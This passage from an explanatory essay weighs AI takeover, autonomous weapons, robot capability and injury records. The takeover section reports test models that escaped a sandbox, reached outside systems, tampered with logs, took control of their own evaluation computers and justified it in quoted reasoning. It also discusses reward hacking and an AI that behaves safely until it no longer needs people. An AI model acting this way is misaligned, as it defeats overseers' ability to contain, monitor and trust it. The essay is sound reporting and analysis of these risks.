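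Yampolskiy expects a much shorter wait. In IBTimes UK's *He Coined the Term 'AI Safety'*, he says that AI could automate all computer work first and that humanoids are "maybe five years behind". Even on his timetable, a very capable AI would depend on human hands for several years, and it might hire people to do physical work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a Meta glove that records what a hand touches and how it moves, and suggests that an AI might pay people to wear such gloves so that it could learn about the physical world.

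The dependence argument is reassuring about early extinction only if the AI plans ahead. A system that is optimising only for its next score might not account for who will repair the power station. The argument is much less reassuring about a takeover in Christiano's sense, because rulers can control the people they depend on, as dictators do with farmers and engineers. Dependence would give people power only if they realised what was happening and agreed to stop working, and BetaKit reports that Christiano expects AI to be able to disrupt that sort of coordination.

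An AI that was waiting for robots would behave just like a safe one, so years of good behaviour would not show that an AI was safe. Researchers would have to examine the model's internal workings, and Astral Codex Ten expects companies under competitive pressure to dismiss any worrying results. It leaves some questions open, such as whether people could bargain with some AIs against others.

Robots would therefore matter more to whether an AI could survive without people than to whether it could cause a catastrophe or take control. This also explains why robot-safety measures look inadequate to people who fear a takeover. Astral Codex Ten jokes about wrapping every robot housekeeper's mop in foam, and suggests more seriously that a superintelligence might break the encryption on a robot's self-destruct switch.

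Some researchers think this view gives robots too little attention. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson argue that advanced AI in physical machines creates risks of its own, which current technology and rules do not adequately address. They say work on the safety of language models is further along.

### What surveys of AI researchers can show

Katja Grace and colleagues published one of the largest surveys on this question in 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 they contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied.

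Some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%, and their mean was about 16% because a minority gave very high numbers. Other respondents estimated the probability of such an outcome caused specifically by human inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. This is odd, since a catastrophe with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same catastrophe with any cause. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

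The low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. The lower figure, 38%, would fall to about 6% of all the researchers contacted if none of those who did not respond shared that view, and rise to about 91% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but estimating a precise figure for the whole field from this survey requires an assumption about those who did not respond.

The survey shows that serious concern about extinction extended beyond a few campaigners in 2023. It can't show that the true risk is 5%, because publishing machine learning papers doesn't give anyone a record of predicting human extinction. The answers also predate the incidents and rapid progress that alarmed Christiano in 2026.

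There seems to be no comparable survey of roboticists. Grace and colleagues recruited through general AI and machine-learning venues, so their results are weak evidence of what people who build robots think. This gap matters because roboticists are better placed to judge how soon machines could run a power station or a mine without people.

### Has anything like this happened?

No AI has taken over a country, and sceptics reasonably ask for evidence as well as argument. People who fear a takeover now usually cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'*, OpenAI was testing two models on cybersecurity tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models found a vulnerability, got online and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for information that would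 improve their results. Spider's Web adds that they tampered with logs. The models ended up controlling the computers that were running their own evaluation.

The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026) quotes from the agents' reasoning. They recognised that attacking outside systems went beyond the task, but concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

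Christiano thinks this followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, with two important differences. The agents did not treat people as obstacles, and they did not aim to take over completely. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he describes the harm from this and similar events as "very small-scale" but says more powerful systems might do irreversible harm.

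The incident is good evidence for the early part of his argument, since models trained to score well did break out, cheat and hide what they had done without anyone asking them to. The later part remains a prediction. Thezvi, who is sympathetic to Christiano, lists several ways a larger incident could stop short of disaster. The AI might get its reward and stop seeking more control, it might decide that the risks were too great, or people might notice in time. He suspects that many readers don't believe such an incident could escalate until it was irreversible.

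Similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta are weaker evidence of escape. In Anthropic's case, an outside evaluation partner exposed live systems by mistake, and in Meta's case, a test was misconfigured. All three companies said the incidents happened during controlled evaluations and they had added safeguards.

### Why informed people still disagree

The economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu interprets the same events differently. He argues in The Korea Times that companies are producing "distorted intelligence" by training models to maximise crude measures such as user approval and test results. He recommends narrower systems with carefully chosen measures, and sees no compelling evidence that models will escape control "if they are better trained and monitored".

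That condition matters a great deal. Acemoglu and Christiano largely agree that the problem arose because training rewarded the score instead of the work, but they disagree about how hard it is to fix. Christiano says no available remedy is reliable yet, so he could accept Acemoglu's sentence and still expect a disaster. Acemoglu's proposal would reduce the danger if companies adopted it, but they are competing to build general systems.

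Others object to the tone of the warnings or to the priorities behind them. At an August conference where Hinton spoke, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li criticised "doomerism", though she also rejected "total utopian talk". Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* grants that very advanced AI could pose extreme risks but favours dealing with more urgent harms first. This argument about how to divide limited money and attention gets weaker the sooner one expects such AI to arrive.

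Each side also questions the other's motives. These suspicions may all be correct, but they don't show whether an AI could take over. IBTimes UK reports that Andrew Ng, a former head of Google Brain, accused people who predict catastrophe of trying to stop others from releasing free software. Infobae relays a remark in Gizmodo that AI-safety organisations raise funds and benefit from urgency. Hinton replies that companies investing in AI have an interest in saying it won't go rogue.

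Much of the disagreement may come from modest differences that compound across several estimates. Suppose one researcher gives a one-in-three chance that AI becomes powerful enough to take over, an even chance that it would then try, and an even chance that it would succeed. Multiplied together, these come to about 8%. Another researcher who halves each number gets about 1%. They would probably agree about most of the evidence, but one would sound alarmed and the other fairly calm.

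In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that rapidly improving AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They also disagree about whether we can learn much from the fairly kind behaviour of today's models about the way far more powerful ones would treat people. But they agree that their odds are not hugely different and that even a 20% chance requires a plan.

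## The case that the danger lies in armed robots and those who use them

In August 2009, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, said the danger was people giving "dumb" machines the capacity to kill, not "Terminator-style" robots conquering the world, according to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009). On this view, a robot can be dangerous without escaping its owner's control, because the owner intends it to kill. The danger depends on who arms the machine, how much they let it decide, and whether the law can restrain them.

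Filler (2026) complains in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that fears of runaway superintelligence distract people from a more immediate danger, as does the idea that war is an optimisation problem that faster computers can solve.

### From remote control to choosing a target

With full remote control, a soldier steers the robot, looks through its camera and fires its gun. Engineers can automate the driving or flying, so the soldier only aims and shoots. They can add software that searches the camera images and suggests targets, with a person approving each attack. They can also let the robot chase a target a person has already picked, even if the radio link drops. In all of these cases, a person still decides what to hit.

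The last step removes that decision. The ICRC's *International Committee of the Red Cross position on autonomous weapon systems* (2020) describes weapons that a person launches but whose sensors trigger a strike when they detect something that fits a "target profile", a general description of what to attack. The user does not choose the specific target, or even know what it will be.

This definition covers some fairly old machines. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, describes the Israeli Harpy, which loiters until it detects a radar signal, checks a database of friendly radars, and dives onto the radar if it finds no match. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) points out that the Aegis and Patriot defence systems already met the Pentagon's definition when running in "auto-fire" mode. The Red Cross wording, read literally, might even cover a landmine,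 with a footstep as the target profile.

*Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) uses a narrower definition. The weapon must also be complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, people can't be sure what it will attack or why. That excludes mines and simple automatic guns. Because definitions differ, a government can truthfully say it has no autonomous weapons while a campaigner truthfully says that armies have had them for years.

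Sparrow gives three military reasons for letting weapons operate without a human controller. First, remote control needs a great deal of radio and satellite capacity, and an enemy can jam or destroy the links. A submarine in combat also has to stay silent. Second, some fighting, especially between aircraft, may become too fast for human reactions. Third, operators get bored, make mistakes and cost money.

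The first of these reasons now applies on the ground too. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, including Sparrow, note in their 2026 *Science Robotics* review, *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, that jamming creates a strong demand for robots that can make decisions without an operator. They mean autonomy in general rather than targeting, but a robot that has lost contact with its operator also can't ask for permission to fire.

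### What armies use and what companies display

Weapons with some autonomy were in use by 2026, though it is hard to tell how much they operated without human control. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in September that countries were already using weapons able to select and attack targets without a person. In November, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reported concern about such capabilities in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and said the degree of human oversight varies. A weapon that can select its own targets may not always be set to do so, and armies have little reason to disclose when it is.

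The evidence on ground robots is thinner. Ukraine has deployed its machine-gun robot, possibly under remote control, but Foundation's Phantom humanoid is still at the trial stage. In May 2026 Foundation released footage of the robot loading a mortar. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026) notes that it "moves gingerly". Sankaet Pathak, who runs Foundation, can imagine autonomous weapons in the future, but loading a mortar requires far less autonomy than choosing a target.

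Chinese firms exhibited police and military humanoids at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing. OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, lists riot control among their intended uses and reports that experts fear misuse if police deploy them on a large scale. The database classes the entry as an incident that has already caused harm, but the reason given is that a different robot, a robot shop attendant, reacted aggressively to a push in what the entry calls a staged event. The entry gives no example of a police humanoid hurting anyone.

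### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from Libya's civil war. In March 2020 the government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, began an offensive against forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar. United Nations (2021), a report by the UN Panel of Experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya, describes how new Turkish equipment changed the fighting.

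The panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area before attacking. The panel added that these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

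The passage does not establish that a Kargu-2 chose and killed a person. The "or" leaves open which kind of drone hit which convoy. The second sentence describes what the weapon could do, but it could still have had an operator during any given attack. The passage names no victim and gives no date or place for a strike.

In the next paragraph the panel refers to "continual harassment" of the retreating units by both combat drones and autonomous weapons, so it evidently believed that both took part. But it gives only one footnote for its whole account of the changing war. The footnote lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, think-tank papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary, so readers can't tell which of these supports the claim about the Kargu-2.

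Three months later, Syriac Press' *Turkey likely used lethal autonomous weapons systems in Libya* (2021) reported that, according to the panel, Turkey had likely used the Kargu-2 "against human targets for the first time". The panel's passage does not call anything a first, and its sentence about the attacks does not say who operated the drones. Syriac Press kept the word "likely", but it presented an account of embargo violations as a historic first, which is close to calling the event the first autonomous killing.

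That may nevertheless have happened. Investigators can identify the drone that hit a convoy from its wreckage, but they would probably need its software records or an honest account from its operator to show that nobody selected the convoy. Whether such an attack would be the first also depends on the definition, since a Harpy that destroys a radar station may kill the crew.

### Can a machine tell a civilian from a soldier?

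The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. Sharkey argued in 2012 that robots lacked three things they would need for this:

- sensors and vision software good enough to recognise a civilian, or a soldier who is wounded or surrendering
- a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could write as code, since the law mostly defines civilians as people who are not combatants
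- the common sense to understand what is happening on a battlefield

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) likewise concluded that fully autonomous robots would be incapable of meeting the legal standards.

The second point has weakened most with time. Modern AI models learn categories from examples, so nobody has to write the definition, and vision software is much better than it was in 2012. The third point still has some force because a person's legal status often isn't visible. Sparrow notes that in some places men carry guns as a matter of honour, and that an unconscious soldier can look like one lying in ambush. He thought such judgements would require AI of roughly human ability. That seemed remote in 2016 and no longer does, but the most capable models run in data centres, which a drone can't reach when its signal is jammed.

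Attackers must also avoid civilian deaths that are out of proportion to the military gain. Sharkey says software can help with the easy part, which is choosing the least harmful weapon. In his example, using a different bomb near a school might kill 50 children instead of 200. The hard part is deciding whether to attack at all, and he wants a responsible commander to make that decision.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who has worked for the US Army, thinks robots could eventually do better than soldiers. A robot can take more risks to make sure of a target because nobody dies if it is destroyed. It does not panic or take revenge, and it can combine information from many sensors quickly. Arkin also points to the poor record of human soldiers, an argument Sparrow finds persuasive. Heller (2023), a lawyer and professor at the University of Copenhagen, disputes the claim that only humans can satisfy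 the laws of war.

How well an autonomous weapon avoids civilians depends a lot on where it is used. Suppose a weapon classifies 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians correctly. In a town with 50 fighters and 5,000 civilians, it would select about 50 of each, so half its targets would be civilians. In a stretch of sea with 50 enemy vessels and 5 civilian ones, the same weapon would select a civilian vessel about once in twenty missions. The figures are invented, but they show why Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons might reliably attack submarines, aircraft or tanks in a confined area but rejects them for fighting insurgents in a city.

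Sharkey replies to Arkin that the promised machine does not exist. Arkin had designed an "ethical governor", software meant to stop a robot from breaking the rules, but it relied on other people to invent sensors that could distinguish a grandmother in a wheelchair from a tank. Sharkey also objects to calling robots "humane". A thermostat can keep a care home warm, he says, but whoever had it installed made the moral decision. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but it doesn't rule out that a better-designed weapon would kill fewer civilians.

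Sparrow challenges the comparison with soldiers instead. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't defend himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. By that standard, a robot that beats the average is not necessarily good enough. But a commander who has to send either soldiers or robots can't choose perfection, and if the robots would kill two civilians where soldiers would kill three, sending them saves a life. Even ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from a group that campaigns for robot arms control, raises the question of whether a machine might sometimes discriminate between fighters and civilians as well as a person, or better.

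Sparrow objects to the compromise of having a human supervisor because a weapon that has to wait for approval loses the speed and resistance to jamming that made armies want autonomy. The weapon would also have to recognise which cases were difficult enough to refer to a person, and that takes much the same judgement as deciding them.

His own objection would remain even if the robots made no mistakes. He argues that killing in war must still involve some recognition of the enemy as a person, and that this is missing when nobody decides that a particular person should die. He admits that the argument is weaker if the robot is only a tool, since the commander is then the killer. He still thinks the argument justifies a ban.

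### Easier wars and unclear blame

The *Science Robotics* paper is mostly about motors, walking and training data. The ethics section, which Sparrow wrote, has one short paragraph on war. It says that legs may give robots more roles in war, and that "critics have alleged" that autonomous weapons make killing and war easier, leave responsibility unclear and violate the human rights of enemy soldiers. Neither RBC-Ukraine nor SMBtech's *Monash Researcher Warns Ethical Frameworks For Legged Robots Are Not Keeping Pace* mentions the critics. Frey and colleagues offer no new evidence for these charges and cite Sparrow's 2016 article, in which he makes the argument about easier wars himself.

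He reasons that leaders hesitate to use force partly because their soldiers may die. If robots do the fighting, fewer soldiers are at risk, and leaders may find some attacks worthwhile that they would otherwise have rejected. Governments may also use robots more aggressively in peacetime because no pilot is at risk.

This is plausible, but it would apply equally to a robot that a soldier controls by radio, and to many other weapons. Sharkey (2012), in *Killing Made Easy*, describes military robots as the latest in a long series of weapons that let people kill from further away, after stones, bows, cannon and aerial bombing. Sparrow acknowledges that the concern isn't specific to autonomous weapons. An enemy who loses only machines may also have less reason to retaliate. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) says that earlier research suggests some influence on leaders' readiness to use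 lethal force, but that the impact "remains unclear".

The answer also matters for Arkin's case, because if autonomous weapons halved the number of civilians killed in each war but made wars three times as common, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

The argument about blame, by contrast, applies mainly to weapons that choose their own targets. When one of them hits a school, the fault may lie with the commander who launched it, the programmer, the manufacturer or the officials who approved it, and each can blame the others. Sharkey says using a weapon without a clear chain of accountability is not a moral option. He quotes two legal scholars, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who reply that trials of individuals are only one way to enforce the laws of war, and that insisting on such trials could block machines that would save civilians. A law could also hold the commander responsible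 for whatever the weapon does. Sharkey thinks that would be unfair when the programmer made the mistake, but it would give commanders a reason not to launch weapons they can't predict.

### The treaty talks

Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. It works by consensus, so a single member can block new rules. In 2021 Japan, the United States and others blocked progress towards binding measures, according to The Japan Times (2021).

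Support for negotiations has grown since then. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from a draft text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign for a ban. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70. On 4 September, a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus after agreeing on elements of an "instrument". They reached consensus by leaving open what kind of instrument it would be, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). In October, 163 states backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument.

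The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Khaama Press reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of an all-night session that failed to overcome Russia's objections.

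The conference agreed to give the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. António Guterres, the secretary-general, had wanted one by the end of 2026. Reporters could reasonably describe the result as either "progress" or "collapse".

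The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the others. This distinction is close to the one Sparrow draws between tanks and infantry, and it could allow the missile defences that governments are unwilling to give up. The ban would probably not stop a police force from using an armed humanoid at a protest, because the convention deals with weapons of war.

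A treaty would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could turn a drone that needs a person's approval into one that doesn't. Billard (2025), in *Safeguards for military robotics are impeded by the realities of warfare*, argues that a losing army has a strong incentive to drop any safeguard that slows it down. Sparrow thinks a global treaty may still be the only way to prevent these weapons, because competition between states drives their development. The states that want a treaty could write one among themselves, but it would not bind the military powers that refused to join.

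## The case that the warnings exaggerate what robots can do

Most warnings about robots assume that the machines can do what their owners, or an AI, want. Sceptics reply that robots mostly can't. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly review of the field, found that robots still failed about 88% of household tasks.

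Robots often fail for mundane reasons. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a robot that could walk on almost any surface but tripped on a very high-friction carpet. Some of Agility Robotics' older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position. It is hard to imagine such machines running a power station without people.

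Rodney Brooks is probably the best-known sceptic. In 2014 he wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI appearing within the next few hundred years, and his recent essays argue that humanoids are far less able than they look. He has a commercial interest, since his company builds wheeled warehouse robots and some investors have asked him why it bothers to build them when humanoids are coming. But he has worked in robotics for almost five decades.

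### Human shapes and staged films

In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks calls a robot's appearance a promise about what it can do. Nobody expects a Roomba, which is a flat disk, to climb stairs or clean windows, but a humanoid has a head and hands, so people expect it to do whatever a person can. A person who can sprint and box can almost certainly hang up a shirt, but engineers have to develop these skills separately in a robot. Brooks mainly worries about disappointed customers, but the same assumption could also frighten people who see a humanoid fight.

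Videos make the problem worse. Brooks complains that most robots in the news are laboratory demonstrations, and that viewers aren't told how many takes the makers needed or whether the robot could do a slightly different task. Some videos are sped up many times, and in others a person is controlling the robot remotely. The humanoid maker Figure criticised older training methods for missing "the messiness of the real world", but Brooks notes that the homes in its own videos are remarkably tidy.

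Remote operation is also a legitimate way to train robots. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that a person steers a robot through a task hundreds of times so that a model can learn from the recordings. But a viewer may not be able to tell whether a video shows a person steering the robot or the trained model controlling it. When the research group Epoch AI reviewed what autonomous robots could do, it left out most industrial robots because they follow scripts or are remotely operated.

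### Why hands are harder than legs

Researchers have been trying to make robots handle objects for more than 65 years, and the usual robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers. Brooks thinks robot hands mainly lack a sense of touch. Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds. After they numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, although she could still see the matches and feel forces in the rest of her hand.

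In 2025 Figure and Tesla were betting that robots could learn such skills from videos of people's hands. Learning from huge amounts of data had worked for speech, images and text. Brooks argues that it worked because engineers already knew how to capture those signals and prepare them for a computer. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back, so a robot that learns only from video misses some of the information that people use.

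Later results have weakened part of this argument. To show how far robots had to go, Brooks cited 15 chores that Holson had proposed as a "Humanoid Olympics", such as cleaning peanut butter off a hand. Within months, robots from the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them. The robots used only cameras, even to turn a key in a lock and spread peanut butter, tasks that Holson had thought would require force sensing. A camera near the fingers shows how much the rubber and the bread deform, and the model can infer the force from that.

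Brooks could fairly answer that he was talking about human dexterity in general. Holson says the same robot might fail with a different sock or different lighting, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. But it is now much harder to name a chore that a robot with only cameras will never do.

Better hands alone don't solve the problem either. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* says the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand. But in DeepMind's July 2026 tests, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid with five-fingered hands succeeded at a dustpan task only 32% of the time. It unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one into a socket only 36% of the time, probably because a bulb already in its socket is lined up with the thread.

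### What three recent results measured

The humanoid that ran Beijing's half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds averaged about 7 metres per second. A year earlier, the fastest humanoid took more than two and a half hours. The race tested speed and endurance on a pre-mapped track, and the robot did not have to handle anything. Sceptics are right that the result is little evidence of whether it could work in a kitchen. But the speed roughly tripled in a year, and a robot of the same weight has about nine times the kinetic energy at three times the speed.

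Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose AI models on ten household and industrial tasks, using a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. Each model practised every task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, the models directed the robot by writing code while a separate controller kept it balanced. That matches Anthropic's finding in July that language models could not control humanoids without such a pretrained controller.

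Astra's 61 successes were spread very unevenly across the tasks. All nine models got full marks for steering through a warehouse, and Astra also got full marks with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor. If full marks means ten successes in ten attempts, these four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes, and it succeeded in only about a third of its other 60 attempts. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher the models racked five dishes in total.

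In the third result, which Google DeepMind announced in Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), it took loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle required. It succeeded 96% of the time in what the company calls a pilot.

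This is much better evidence of useful work than a dance or a race, but one attempt in 25 failed. If the 96% applies to each bracket, a robot filling trays of ten would get all ten right on the first try in about 66% of trays (0.96¹⁰), although Apollo 2 could fill some gaps by itself. DeepMind's Kanishka Rao told Ars Technica that the last 4% would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*.

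### Clumsy now, clumsy for decades, or harmless

Sceptics often treat three claims as one: that robots are clumsy now, that they will stay clumsy for decades, and that clumsy robots are harmless. The evidence for each claim is very different.

Today's robots are clumsy at handling things, and they do worse on longer jobs. Robots' Last Exam, published on 28 November 2026, tested nine AI models on 16 whole jobs, such as preparing a drink in a simulated café. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that none of them completed any of the jobs with a simulated robot body. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five when it controlled free-floating grippers instead. It also completed 46 of 80 short tasks that started from a prepared state. A robot with that success rate at each step would get through five steps in a row only about 6% of the time.

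The models are also slow. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement.

The evidence that robots will stay clumsy for decades is much weaker. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot-control tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress in the year to August 2026 but then improved sharply. Playground sells evaluations, so it benefits from excitement about robots. It also says that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

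Some of the slowness is easy to fix without a smarter AI. In an experiment that Laurente-Ticong describes, Astra used robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. With better control software and the same model, it succeeded every time and typically took four minutes, which is still very slow for three bottles.

Sceptics have a stronger case on reliability. Brooks estimates that after a laboratory demonstration, a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement before it works 99.9% of the time at low cost, and ten more years for each additional nine (99.99%, and so on). Self-driving cars roughly fit this pattern. Holson notes that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

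Clumsy robots can still be dangerous, and Brooks keeps his distance from walking humanoids because they fall. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine still broke it at least once. A robot that misjudges its grip on a plate could do the same with a patient's arm. Hindustan Times reports that the average price of a Unitree humanoid fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, so more people can afford a robot that isn't yet reliable.

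Clumsiness also does little to protect people from armed robots, because a drone that dives onto a vehicle or a machine gun on wheels doesn't need dexterous hands. The sceptics' case is strongest against warnings of a robot uprising or of an AI that does without human workers, since both would require millions of machines to work reliably for years.

### How earlier forecasts fared

One alarmed forecast dates from 1948, when Alan Turing wrote that a machine might have to roam the countryside to learn about the world, and that "the danger to the ordinary citizen would be serious". Brooks calls this prescient. It seems only half right so far, because engineers found that robots could learn a great deal from recordings and simulations without roaming.

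In 2012 Human Rights Watch reported that some experts expected fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years. By 2026 countries were already using weapons that could choose their own targets, so those experts had, if anything, overestimated how long these weapons would take. The dates in recent forecasts of an AI takeover have not yet arrived.

Among recent forecasts by sceptics, Holson's was the most clearly wrong. He expected it to be a year or a year and a half before robots could do his hardest tasks, but they did almost all of them within three months. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. Brooks's remark about malevolent AI is harder to judge because it covers centuries and the takeover scenarios do not require malevolence.

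Enthusiasts have made bolder predictions. Brooks wrote in September 2025 that investors were telling him humanoids would take over most human jobs in two years. With less than a year left, that prediction looks hopeless. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics laboratory Pantograph, now expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. If he is right, Soares's worry about robots that build more robots will become much more urgent.

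Robots have tended to perform new tasks sooner than sceptics expected, but have taken longer than enthusiasts expected to perform them reliably. A warning based on a video of a new skill can therefore be right about the direction of progress but wrong by a decade about when the skill will matter.

### Measurements that would settle it

Current benchmarks can't settle whether the warnings exaggerate what robots can do. GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, but Understanding Robots found that it did well on tasks that needed general knowledge and badly on those that needed precise movements. A few more precision tasks might have put another model first. Small samples also make results less reliable. A robot that succeeds in all ten attempts could easily have a true success rate of 80%, because a robot with that rate will succeed ten times out of ten about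 11% of the time.

To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a company would need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. It should include tests in rooms and with objects the robot has never encountered, publish every attempt, and say how often a person stepped in. DeepMind's Carolina Parada says developers have to choose between high accuracy at particular jobs and a wide range of abilities, so a good score on one job would not show that a robot is reliable at many.

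Brooks's timetable is also testable. To get from 96% to 99.9%, the Mercedes-Benz robots would have to fail one-fortieth as often. His ten-year rule would look much too slow if they and their rivals did this on ordinary factory work by 2029, and right if they were still at 98%. Brooks also offers a good test of touch, in which a robot has to reach into a bag pocket it can't see into, recognise the objects by feel and pull out the right one.

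None of this would measure danger directly. That would require manufacturers to publish how often their robots fall or hit someone per thousand hours of operation near people, and how hard each impact is.

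## Whether injury records show danger rising with capability

The longest records of robot injuries come from factories. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 78% of them, the robot hit or crushed the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In one case that safety investigators examined, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed the worker.

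A robot needs very little capability to cause such an accident. An arm that only repeats one movement can kill a person who enters its cage without cutting the power. Deaths also stayed fairly level, at seven to nine in each five- or six-year period, while worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. If installations in American factories grew at anything like that rate, deaths per robot fell.

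Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in reports to the US workplace-safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. The injuries were severe but mostly not fatal. Fixed robots caused 54 of the accidents, and the main injuries were amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23, or 30%, and mainly broke legs and feet. They accounted for only 17% of the deaths in Layne's study. Mobility may be making robots more dangerous, but there may also have been more mobile robots in the later years, and leg and foot injuries are rarely fatal.

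South Korean records show a similar pattern. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019, drawn from government statistics and investigation reports. In 52% of them, a machine trapped or crushed part of the worker's body. Of all the accidents, 43% happened during maintenance. Another 46% happened while the robot was operating, but typically during an irregular task, such as removing a stray object without stopping the robot properly.

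### Fewer claims in Ohio

The largest set of injury records comes from Ohio's state workers' compensation system. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 claims. Annual claims fell by 51% over the period, and claims for injuries that kept someone off work for at least eight days fell by 61%. Most injuries led to fewer than eight days off work, if any, but one worker died and six became permanently unable to work.

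Nobody had labelled these claims as robot injuries, so the researchers searched the short description attached to each claim for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "AGV" (automated guided vehicle). This gave them 2,399 candidates. Three reviewers then rated each description on a five-point scale from "definitely robot-related" to "definitely not", and discussed the uncertain ones. They kept 45% of the candidates. Layne also used a keyword search, because the official death records had no separate code for robots.

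This method misses any accident whose description calls the robot a "welder" or a "press". The Ohio system also leaves out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves and probably include some of the heaviest users of robots. But "robot-related" is a broad category. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and in 19% of claims the robot had no power at the time.

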